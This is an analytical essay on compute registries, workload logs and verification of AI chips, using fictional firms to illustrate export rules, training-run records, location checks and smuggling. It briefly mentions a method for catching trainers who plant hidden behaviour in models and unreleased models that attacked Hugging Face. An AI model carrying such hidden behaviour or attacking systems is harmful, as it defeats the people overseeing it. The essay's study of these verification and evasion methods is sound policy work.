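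The export rule of 16 November 2026 brought back know-your-customer questions, this time to find Chinese users. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a data centre outside the United States if it gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The limit applies to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, and to intermediaries that knowingly serve one. A customer with 760 H100s would need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's compute threshold. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, officials will treat a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation.

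Fjordline could answer the questions about Larkspur from its contract. For the other 20,000 chips, it knows only the reseller, which would have to identify its customers. A chain of three or four resellers would be hard to trace, and any of them could be careless or dishonest.

Despite this weakness, the customer record fills the largest gap in a register of owners by showing who uses chips they don't own. ChinaTalk estimates that roughly a fifth of China's AI computing power comes from remote access to chips outside the country. A government could also combine reports from several cloud companies to add up the chips of a developer that had split its orders among them.

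The record is less informative when a developer owns its data centres, since the company is then reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues would include such companies anyway, so that no company could avoid the rules by calling its compute use internal.

### Training runs

Suppose Larkspur uses half of its 80,000 chips for 90 days to train a new model. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A record of the run would list the developer, the dates, the expected and actual FLOP, and perhaps the owner of the weights.

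Keep the Future Human, an essay on AI policy, proposed that US law require companies to register every training run above an estimated 10^25 FLOP in a government database. Larkspur would pass that figure after about seven days, so officials would have nearly three months to ask questions before training ended. If companies had to report only finished models, officials would have no time to ask questions before training ended.

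Lawmakers would have to decide which operations count toward a training run. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a failed attempt, 1.5 × 10^25 on generating training text with an older model, and 8 × 10^25 on the final run. The total is 8 × 10^25 if only the final run counts, or 1.15 × 10^26 if everything does. Only the second total exceeds California's compute threshold. A broad definition seems better because companies could otherwise stay under the threshold by moving work out of the final run, but it would require them to keep careful records of failed experiments.

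The US Commerce Department came close to collecting such records. In September 2024, it proposed that companies report every quarter if they had done either of two things in that period, or planned to do so within six months:

- trained a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquired a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The department would then have sent each company detailed questions on the subjects in the executive order, such as security and safety tests. It expected no more than 15 companies to qualify, few enough for officials to read the answers properly. Fjordline's cluster has almost exactly the peak speed specified in the proposal, so unplugging a few hundred chips might have determined whether the company had to report.

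The rule never took effect because it depended on the revoked executive order. Its design is still a good starting point, since it covered both the machines and the models and reserved detailed questions for the few companies that mattered. But if a registry rests on an executive order, a new president can end it on their first day in office.

Even with the training record, officials would know nothing about Larkspur's other 40,000 chips. Larkspur could be using them to serve customers or to run hundreds of experiments for its next model, each too small to report.

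### Dean and Larsen's workload log

A workload log would fill that gap. On 17 November, a week after Lifland called for such logs, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out how the logs might work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want to slow AI development by moving computing power from making models more capable to other uses, and to let outsiders confirm that a company has done so.

The company would first log every job, recording the chip type, the time and the chip-hours used. The other fields would depend on the kind of work.

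| Kind of work | Other fields in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner, its code and datasets, links to any jobs or AI agents it started, and a link to the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account key, the model, the number of tokens, the conversation, and whether the company trains on it |
| The company's own use of its models | The account key, the model, the number of tokens, the conversation, and links to any AI research jobs it launched |
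| Monitoring | The monitor's owner, the model, the number of tokens, the conversation, and links to the work it monitors |

The log would leave out conversations that the company has agreed not to keep. The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start much of the work. One instruction to an agent might launch a hundred jobs, and without the links an auditor would see a hundred unrelated entries.

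The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose a company uses 50,000 H100s for research and 20,000 newer chips to serve customers. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 50% of the total, but if each counts as 3.5, perhaps because the company compares the chips' memory speed instead of their arithmetic speed, research takes 42%. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish the rates they use.

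Next, people and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms, producing or filtering data, and using AI internally for any of these. A project that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company would also estimate how much computing power was idle, for example because chips were spare, broken or not yet in use.

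Applying the proposal's example percentages to Larkspur's 80,000 chips gives the following totals for two weeks.

| Use | Share | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 17.2 million |
| Serving customers | 19% | 5.1 million |
| Customer use that the company also trains on | 2% | 0.5 million |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 1.1 million |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 1.1 million |
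| Idle | 7% | 1.9 million |

Larkspur's big training run accounts for 13.4 million of these chip-hours. The log also covers the other 3.8 million, which went into capabilities research and development and are missing from the training record.

In the proposal's example of a slower pace, capabilities work, including the customer use that feeds back into training, falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. Serving customers rises to 51%. At 20%, Larkspur could use only 16,000 chips for its training run, even if it gave up every other experiment, and the run would take 225 days instead of 90. The company could earn money in the meantime by serving more customers, so the slower pace would be less painful than switching the chips off.

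Every two weeks, the company would publish its percentages, its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancy the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects reported as outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the computing power reported as outside that category really belonged in it, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. If the figure were 2%, the chance would be only 45%, though it would rise quickly over several disclosures. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

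An outside auditor would then verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include it in the framework they publish under California's SB 53, and later move it into financial filings or a stricter legal regime. This would give managers a strong reason to check the numbers themselves, since a chief executive who signs a false statement could face penalties.

Dean and Larsen believe that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would have strong reasons to get around it. A company might do prohibited work on computers outside the log or describe capabilities work as something else. Staff could mislabel work without deliberately lying, since people with a limit to meet tend to classify borderline projects in the way that suits them. Dean and Larsen argue that with stronger auditing the error could stay at about 6% even against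 a determined company, though this figure is an estimate rather than a trial result.

If the 6% error is a share of all Larkspur's computing power, it comes to 10.4 million chip-hours over 90 days, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation as before. The audit could easily confirm that Larkspur had cut capabilities work from 66% to 20%, but it could not rule out a hidden training run 1.5 times the size of the European threshold. The estimate, if correct, is therefore good enough to verify a general slowdown but not a ban on training.

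In a version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a period of very rapid AI-driven progress by a year. They expect this delay to be too little by itself and would use the year to put stronger policies in place.

### What counts as making AI more capable?

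The hardest part of keeping the log is separating capabilities work from everything else. A Larkspur team that teaches a model to admit uncertainty is doing safety research, but customers will also find the model more useful. A team that makes the company's chips serve customers more efficiently may discover methods that also speed up experiments.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that companies could not evade by relabeling their work. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities, because wrongly including harmless work does less damage than leaving out work that speeds up AI. They also ignore activities that need little computing power. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything a company does, because it would give companies no reason to move computing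 power into safety research. It would also count outside access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

Overcounting capabilities work also does harm, and the harm grows as the cap tightens. Under a 20% cap, Larkspur has 5.4 million chip-hours for capabilities work every two weeks. If auditors put half of its 1.1 million chip-hours of other research into that category, the company loses about a tenth of its allowance and may decide to cut the safety research first.

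An earlier proposal from Lifland and colleagues would partly avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results from a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps starting at 5% and rising to 25%. A company could do capabilities research with that share, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would benefit. Auditors could mostly check whether the company had published the work, which is much simpler than judging its purpose. But companies might keep their best models and code out of these projects, making the safety research less relevant to the systems that need it. Auditors could allow exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design.

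Publication looks like the better rule for safety research that doesn't need secret code, and classification is probably unavoidable for the rest. Neither rule has to be perfect if the aim is a large cut, because a cut from 66% to 20% leaves much more room for honest disagreement than one from 25% to 20%.

### Models

The last record begins when Larkspur's model is ready for release. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that governments require developers to register such a model before they deploy it. The entry would describe:

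- the developer, and whether the model is open-weight;
- the model's size, general design and functions;
- the computing power, hardware and data used in training it;
- the security protecting it;
- the results of the developer's tests, and how the developer monitors the model after release.

Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. To save effort, they could group similar models into families and keep full details only for the most capable ones.

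A government couldn't use the registry itself to block a model that had failed its tests, because registration would not be a licence. Regulators in other industries often start with registration. Companies that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical each year in the European Union must register it and supply safety data, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register them and accept inspections. McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to register, and would require businesses to check that the frontier models they use are registered. Larkspur could then lose most of its customers by leaving a model off the list, which might matter more than the fine.

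The proposal's main weakness is that it requires developers to register a model only before public deployment. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so OpenAI would not yet have had to register it. A registry designed today should require an entry when a developer first uses a model internally. The developer would have fewer test results then, but it could add the rest before release.

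Officials can learn much more about danger from a model record than from a count of chips, although the record is only as reliable as the developer's tests. It is also more useful when they can compare it with the other records. If Larkspur's log included a model that appears in no registry, for example, officials could ask what it is.

### Cost

Registering chips would take the least paperwork. A register of the world's stock would have millions of entries, but many countries keep larger registers of cars. The harder problem is paying for staff to follow up missing or suspicious reports. Convergence Analysis judged that the Commerce Department bureau that would run an American register was severely underfunded. It also noted that a president can order the bureau to start the register but generally needs Congress to provide more money.

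Customer and model records would mostly reuse information that companies already have, and they would apply only to very large customers and very capable models. Workload logs require more effort, because a company must label every job, link it to related jobs and show auditors enough to judge what the job is for. This still looks affordable for a leading developer. At $2 per chip-hour, Larkspur pays about $1.4 billion a year for its 80,000 chips. If logging and auditing cost $20 million, they would add 1.4% to that. Some of the cost would be the same for a company of any size, so the burden could be proportionally much heavier for one with a hundredth as many chips. It therefore makes sense to limit the duty to companies near the frontier.

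A registry does not restrict anyone by itself, so Convergence Analysis expected it to have little effect on innovation, but noted that a registry would make later limits on computing power easier to introduce. People who distrust the government may oppose a registry for that reason.

### Trade secrets and privacy

A workload log would contain some of the most valuable information in the AI industry. The entries for research jobs include the code and data, so an auditor could learn how Larkspur trains its models. Even the published percentages would help competitors. If Larkspur's capabilities share jumped from 40% to 70%, its rivals could guess that it had begun a major training run and roughly when the new model would be ready.

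Publishing the figures three months late would reduce this problem, as long as auditors and regulators still received them every two weeks. Rivals would then learn about the training run near its end. The public would also learn late that a company had broken its promise to slow down, but a regulator could already have acted. That seems a reasonable trade-off once regulators have the power to act. But while disclosures remain voluntary, pressure comes mainly from the public and other companies, and a three-month delay would remove much of it.

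An audit could also expose customers' private information, because the log includes their conversations unless they have an agreement that prevents the company from keeping them. A hospital might have such an agreement, but a person asking about an illness from home probably wouldn't. An auditor rarely needs to know who a customer is to decide whether a job was serving one, so the company could replace account keys with random numbers. It could also show auditors only a small sample of conversations. When the company doesn't keep conversations, auditors would have only token counts and similar data to classify the work.

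Customer records at cloud companies raise fewer concerns because a limit of several hundred chips excludes almost all individuals and most businesses that use AI. Governments could still misuse the records to pressure a company they disliked, which is an argument for defining in law how officials may use them.

### The database as a target

A foreign spy who obtained a complete registry would learn where the chips are, which developer is using them, how that developer protects its model weights, and which of its models scored highest in tests of dangerous capabilities. A saboteur could use the chips' location and the developer's identity to choose a site, and a thief could use the security details and test results to choose which model to steal.

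The danger varies by record. Fjordline's data centre is a very large building with its own power supply, and anyone with satellite images can probably find it already. A list of addresses adds little for sites of that size, although the number of chips at each one might still be useful to an attacker. Details of security measures and unpublished test results are much harder to obtain elsewhere. McKernon and colleagues want their registry to hold both, though they also want it to be confidential and secure. A government could reduce the damage from a break-in by asking only whether a developer meets a named security standard, and inspecting the details at the developer's site.

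The case against a central database is strongest for workload logs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a system in which the company keeps the readable records and gives the verifier only signed hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches, but the code doesn't reveal the file's contents, so a spy who broke into the verifier's database couldn't read the records. The verifier can later choose records at random and have the company enter them into a secure computing environment, which releases only an answer in an agreed form.

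This protects against theft from the verifier, though the company's own copy remains a target. A matching hash proves only that the company has not changed the record since the hash was made, so someone must still establish that the record was true to begin with. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that people can verify now or in the near future, but more thorough checks generally require more access. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves some uncertainty.

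A government database of chips, clusters and large customers seems worth the risk, because officials can't find an unknown developer using records that only the developer holds. Workload logs concern companies that officials have already identified, so those companies can keep the logs and auditors can inspect them on site.

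## Could outsiders check what a registry says?

Outsiders could already check much of a compute registry, including whether the listed chips are where they should be, by visiting data centres and reading chip makers' sales records. It would be far harder to prove that the registry lists every chip, or that the listed chips are doing only the work their owners declared. Someone could cheat by defeating any one of these three checks.

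*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the first full design combining a directory of chip owners, random inspections, and training records that the chips help to keep. The design is meant to let governments detect any forbidden training run above an agreed size without seeing a company's data or models.

### Are all the chips listed?

The best place to count chips is the factory. In 2023, according to Shavit, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Monitors could watch their production lines and then follow the chips through the firms that cut and package them. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible.

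This count works only if the monitors know about every plant, so Shavit suggests tracking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The count also misses chips that makers have already sold. Governments can compare past sales with declared holdings, but even a small error matters. The world has at least 15 million H100-equivalents, so a count that was 99% complete could miss 150,000. Working together at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days. Most would probably be broken or scattered among many owners, but a determined government might gather enough to matter.

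Inspectors can detect missing chips by sampling the registry, but they can't find unlisted chips that way. Suppose Fjordline, the fictional cloud company with 100,000 chips in Norway, secretly sold 5,000 of them. An inspector who asked to see 60 chips chosen at random from the list would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^60). If Fjordline had instead bought 5,000 unregistered chips, the inspector could check every chip on the list and find nothing wrong.

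Someone therefore has to look for undeclared sites. Satellite images can show a large data centre such as Fjordline's under construction, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off. If Fjordline split its chips among a hundred buildings, each building would draw only 1.4 megawatts and could look like an ordinary business. Training across so many sites would be slower, but developers are getting better at it.

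Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a supplement because an owner could build a data centre underground or underwater. They point out that hiding a site creates other risks for the owner. For example, few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and any of their staff might reveal it.

### Are they in the right place?

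Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as ready to use, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Visits can also be staged. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) advises inspectors to check visitors' and hosts' credentials, look for altered labels and make sure the equipment works. A working chip can sign a message with a secret key stored inside it, which a dummy cannot do.

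A video tour costs less than a visit, but the owner could replace the live video with footage that AI generates in real time. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular server.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had moved the chips abroad would struggle to meet the deadline. Removing a few chips should not disrupt a data centre much, since staff already replace faulty ones. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls, and embassy staff would need training to recognise a fake.

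A check based on signal delay could run all the time. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

with both times in milliseconds. If processing takes no time, a 10-millisecond round trip allows 5 milliseconds each way and puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

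How much this proves depends on where the server is. Singapore is more than 2,000 kilometres from mainland China, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there would show that the chip was not in mainland China. The same reply to a server in Bangkok would not rule out mainland China, because the southern tip of Yunnan province is a little over 800 kilometres away. Neither reply would identify the building, the owner or the work the chip was doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes some benefit in this imprecision, because a device could show that it was in an allowed area without revealing exactly where.

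An owner can hide a chip's location by delaying its reply, but the chip then fails any test that requires a fast answer. Making a distant chip look closer is more useful to a cheat, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could do this with private high-speed links. These would fool a verifier who estimated distance from ordinary internet delays, but an ordinary fibre link could not beat the limit in the formula. Radio links and hollow fibres carry signals faster, at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would conclude only that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 kilometres. The method also fails if someone takes control of the trusted server, and it can't locate unconnected chips, such as those in a warehouse or on a ship.

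The most serious weakness is that an owner might extract the chip's secret key, in which case a decoy in Singapore could answer for a chip that is now in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried instead to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they succeed depends on the chip and on a starting number that the verifier chooses. The chip's answers to many starting numbers would be recorded before it is sold, and the verifier would then use each number only once so that the owner couldn't reuse an old answer.

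Tee and Happel ran the program 480 times on 24 Nvidia H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs always did. But the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for two runs was 98.5%. Even at that accuracy, the program would misidentify 1,500 of Fjordline's 100,000 chips, and telling 100,000 chips apart is harder than telling 24 apart.

Timing is a further problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the program just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, and could then move the chip 2,900 kilometres further away without delaying the reply. The fingerprint therefore looks more promising for confirming which chip an inspector has in front of them than for measuring how far away a chip is.

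*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that location checks based on delay would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald think they could be in place in about one year, at a cost of less than $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. So one year seems plausible for a system that catches ordinary smugglers. Protecting the keys against a government with a good laboratory will probably take longer.

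### Are they doing the declared work?

In Shavit's scheme, each chip pauses at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. Software built into the chip computes a hash of the copy and stores it where the owner can't change it. The owner keeps the copy and a full record of the training run: the data in order, the settings, and complete versions of the model saved at various points. When an inspector later finds a hash on a chip, the owner has to produce the training record that led to those weights.

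Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Shavit therefore builds on proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The verifier picks two neighbouring saved versions of the model, W₁ and W₂, and repeats only the training between them with the declared data. If the result is W₂′, the verifier checks that

‖W₂ − W₂′‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The small tolerance ε is necessary because repeating the same training on real hardware gives slightly different results.

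Suppose a company divides its record into 1,000 segments and fakes 100 of them. A verifier who reran 22 segments at random would have a 90% chance of catching at least one fake, using 2.2% of the original computation. If the company faked only one segment, the chance would be about 2%. The method is much better at exposing extensive faking than a small change.

Even repeating the right segment may not expose the fake, because researchers have since found ways to construct false records that pass the original test. Shavit's task is even harder, since a cheating company has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on training. Shavit suggests that companies commit to their data and settings before training starts, and that verifiers keep some of their tests secret. Committing to data in advance works badly for reinforcement learning, because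 much of the data comes from the model's own attempts and doesn't exist before training. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, when developers used far less reinforcement learning.

*PoTS* (2025) describes a later method that checks individual training steps and costs up to 70% less than auditing by full retraining. It is designed to catch a trainer who plants hidden behaviour in a model, a narrower problem than catching a government that hides an entire training run.

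To protect trade secrets, Shavit proposes running these tests on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part in the forbidden run. If inspections cover a period of T days, Shavit's formula simplifies to

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

where s is the number of chips to inspect, p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the owner's chips that took part, and f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day.

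A company with 100,000 H100s that performed 10^25 FLOP of forbidden training in 30 days would need about 3,900 chips at full speed, or 3.9% of its stock. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 3,900 would hold at least one. Inspecting 62 chips would then give a 90% chance of finding evidence. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the run would occupy more chips, and 24 inspections would give the same chance. Only snapshots taken after the run passes its legal limit count as evidence, so the 10^25 FLOP excludes training done up to that limit.

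Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could detect runs of this size anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumed that each would check 1,000 chips a year, and that the world had 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100. That is about twice the stock Epoch estimated for January 2026, so his estimate is still reasonable. But catching runs a tenth as large would take roughly ten times as many inspectors. If training efficiency triples every year, the number needed to catch a model of a given ability would too, even if nobody made any more chips.

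A more basic difficulty with the scheme is that AI chips can also run climate models and other scientific programs. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell these programs from AI training, so he would exempt some chips from taking snapshots. An owner could try to hide a training run on the exempt chips.

A verifier must also rule out extra work on the monitored chips. The run that Larkspur, the fictional developer, declared in the previous section implies 40% utilisation. If its chips could reach 50%, Larkspur could have finished early and secretly performed another 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the European threshold. Even a perfect proof that the declared run took place would not reveal the extra work.

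Baker and colleagues would look for three signs of hidden work: declared jobs that took longer than they should, chips that used more power than those jobs needed, and patterns of power or heat that didn't match the jobs. The second sign is useful only if the verifier can estimate how much power the declared jobs should use. Such estimates always have some error, and Dean and Larsen hoped to keep the error in theirs to about 6%.

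In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested whether a chip's work can be identified from the electric current it draws. It used recordings from an Nvidia H200 as the chip trained models, answered requests and did work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, periods of training were hidden in work the owner would have declared as answering requests. This is the right kind of test, because a company under a limit on training would have good reason to disguise it that way. A real data centre would be harder to read than one chip, and a company could also try to shape the current to match the work it declared.

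*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's external network connection. The verifier would hash and timestamp all the data that passed through it, and the owner would later have to show that the declared jobs accounted for all of that data. The verifier would not need to trust the owner's chips, but someone would still have to control what people carried in and out of the building, since staff could bring in data or take out a finished model on a disk.

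### How ready are these methods?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle be enough to answer all three questions, so if one failed, the others might still reveal a violation.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they used | Many chips have basic versions, which attackers can probably defeat | Fixing a flaw may mean replacing the chips |
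| Network taps | Separate devices copy some of the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest version needs redesigned equipment | Useless on encrypted data without the key |
| Physical sensors | Sensors measure power and heat, while trusted chips repeat samples of the work | Needs research, but could be added to existing chips | Too imprecise to find small violations |
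| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations safely and perhaps earn a reward | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal violations | Governments already do this | Other countries can't easily verify the findings |

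The three technical layers would remain open to cheating until researchers made substantial progress, built prototypes and let skilled attackers try to break them. Security features in chips could provide the most precise results but may take the longest to fix. For example, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors avoid that expense, though precise measurements might require one for every chip.

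Research on secure monitoring devices for AI chips has received little money. In 2024, one funder granted it $4.1 million, about the price of 140 H100s. More spending would probably bring the devices sooner, but some of the problems have no known solution even in theory, so nobody can promise when they will be ready.

The highest standard of AI audit that researchers have defined combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous checks for deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes those researchers as calling it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

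People are the most readily available source of evidence, because large AI projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government could choose a small, loyal team and watch its members closely, and AI that automates research would let such a team do more. Evidence from people could therefore become less reliable as technical methods of verification improve.

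### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

People often cite the IAEA as a model for checking AI agreements. Its inspectors compare a country's accounts of nuclear material with what they find at declared sites, and also use cameras, satellite images and environmental samples.

Much of this would work for chips. In some ways they are easier to account for than uranium, because each has its own serial number and inspectors can count them exactly. The IAEA uses cameras in cases that reveal tampering, and similar cameras could monitor server rooms. Inspectors also check a nuclear plant's design during construction, and doing the same at a data centre would help them find hidden rooms. Secrecy about locations need not be an obstacle, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

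Shavit points out that nuclear inspectors also deal with equipment that has both peaceful and military uses. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, depending on how long they run and how the operator connects them. But inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is, and stray particles can reveal what a plant has made. A chip looks the same whether it has trained a dangerous model or forecast the weather, so unless someone has recorded its work, inspectors may find no evidence of what it did.

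Software also changes much faster than a nuclear plant. A company can switch its chips from serving customers to training a model between two visits, which is why Shavit wanted snapshots at random moments. The finished model is a file that anyone can copy, whereas a bomb requires enriched uranium that somebody has to produce and move. The amount needed for a bomb hardly changes from year to year, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability may fall by two-thirds in a year. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to find ever smaller violations to provide the same protection.

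Nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The IAEA then began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear abilities, as well as its declared sites. For AI, this would mean tracking chip production, power supplies, specialist staff and spending from the beginning, because visiting only registered data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq.

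### Would the checks be good enough?

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments need no new technology to verify a slowdown. Under its proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, question staff and examine the machines. Companies already log most of this information for their own purposes, so inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power.

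This optimism depends on full access for inspectors and a chip supply concentrated enough to reveal any large hidden project. The argument is strong if both conditions hold, because a company could hardly run 40,000 chips for three months without leaving traces in its records, its electricity bills and its employees' memories. Inspectors with full access could also read a job's code and ask the person who wrote it what it was for, instead of inferring its purpose from its power use.

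The pessimistic view assumes that governments would refuse to show a rival their most valuable technology. Inspectors would then have to rely on methods that protect secrets, which a capable state could probably defeat today. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and spies steal files. This is only partly convincing, since a government that loses some secrets to spies may still refuse to hand over the rest, especially if the work is military.

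Even complete access to every known company would not show inspectors an undeclared laboratory. AI Frontiers proposes finding such sites by comparing production records with declared chips, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This should reveal a missing stock of a million chips, but might not reveal 10,000, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month while drawing some 14 megawatts.

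A country could also refuse inspection altogether. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. That is reasonable if the country has already agreed to inspections, but other governments would still know only that something may be wrong.

The optimistic verdict seems right for a government checking companies on its own territory, since it can compel access and punish refusal. It also seems right between rival governments for very large projects at known companies, if both sides admit inspectors. Nobody can yet rule out smaller hidden projects, and research on sensors and secure chips would help only with chips inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues accept that no system could prevent violations indefinitely as computing gets cheaper. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences.

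## Would these measures hold across jurisdictions?

These measures would only partly hold across jurisdictions. A government can regulate developers and data centres on its own territory, but smugglers carry chips across borders, foreign customers rent computing power over the internet, and anyone can download an open-weight model. The United States has considerable power to restrict chips because American companies design most of them, but no country can do much to control a model once its weights are public.

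### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers evade the restrictions by selling chips to companies in third countries, which send them on to China. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. News reports such as Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) often repeat only the central figure.

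Later estimates are higher. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI calculated how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Tavenner (2026) cites another figure in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a third from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry.

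| Estimate | Period | Amount | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Cited by Tavenner | 2024 and 2025 | More than 450,000 chips | Not given |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90% interval) |
| SemiAnalysis | Recent years | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | Not given |

The later figures are closer than they look. Nvidia's newest chips each count as two or more H100-equivalents, so 450,000 of them could supply roughly the computing power in Epoch's estimate. Tom's Hardware converted 1.5 gigawatts into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips by counting only the chips' own power draw. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers servers and cooling, at about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, it is enough for 1.1 million H100s, which is within Epoch's interval.

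The smuggled chips in Epoch's central estimate make up about 4% of the world's AI computing power but around a third of China's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The chips belong to many owners, and nobody could gather them all for one training run. But a company with a tenth of them could reach California's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks.

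Court cases account for a small part of this. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged the three men linked to Super Micro who allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers. Diario TI reports that, according to the prosecutors, an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion in servers over two years, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. In October, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million. Authorities in Taiwan accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The paperwork named Japan as the destination, but 74 reached China. These are accusations, and the defendants may be acquitted.

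If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the $810 million in the two American cases would have bought about 20,000 chips, or roughly 3% of Epoch's central estimate. Much of the rest depends on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected, which helps explain the estimate's wide interval.

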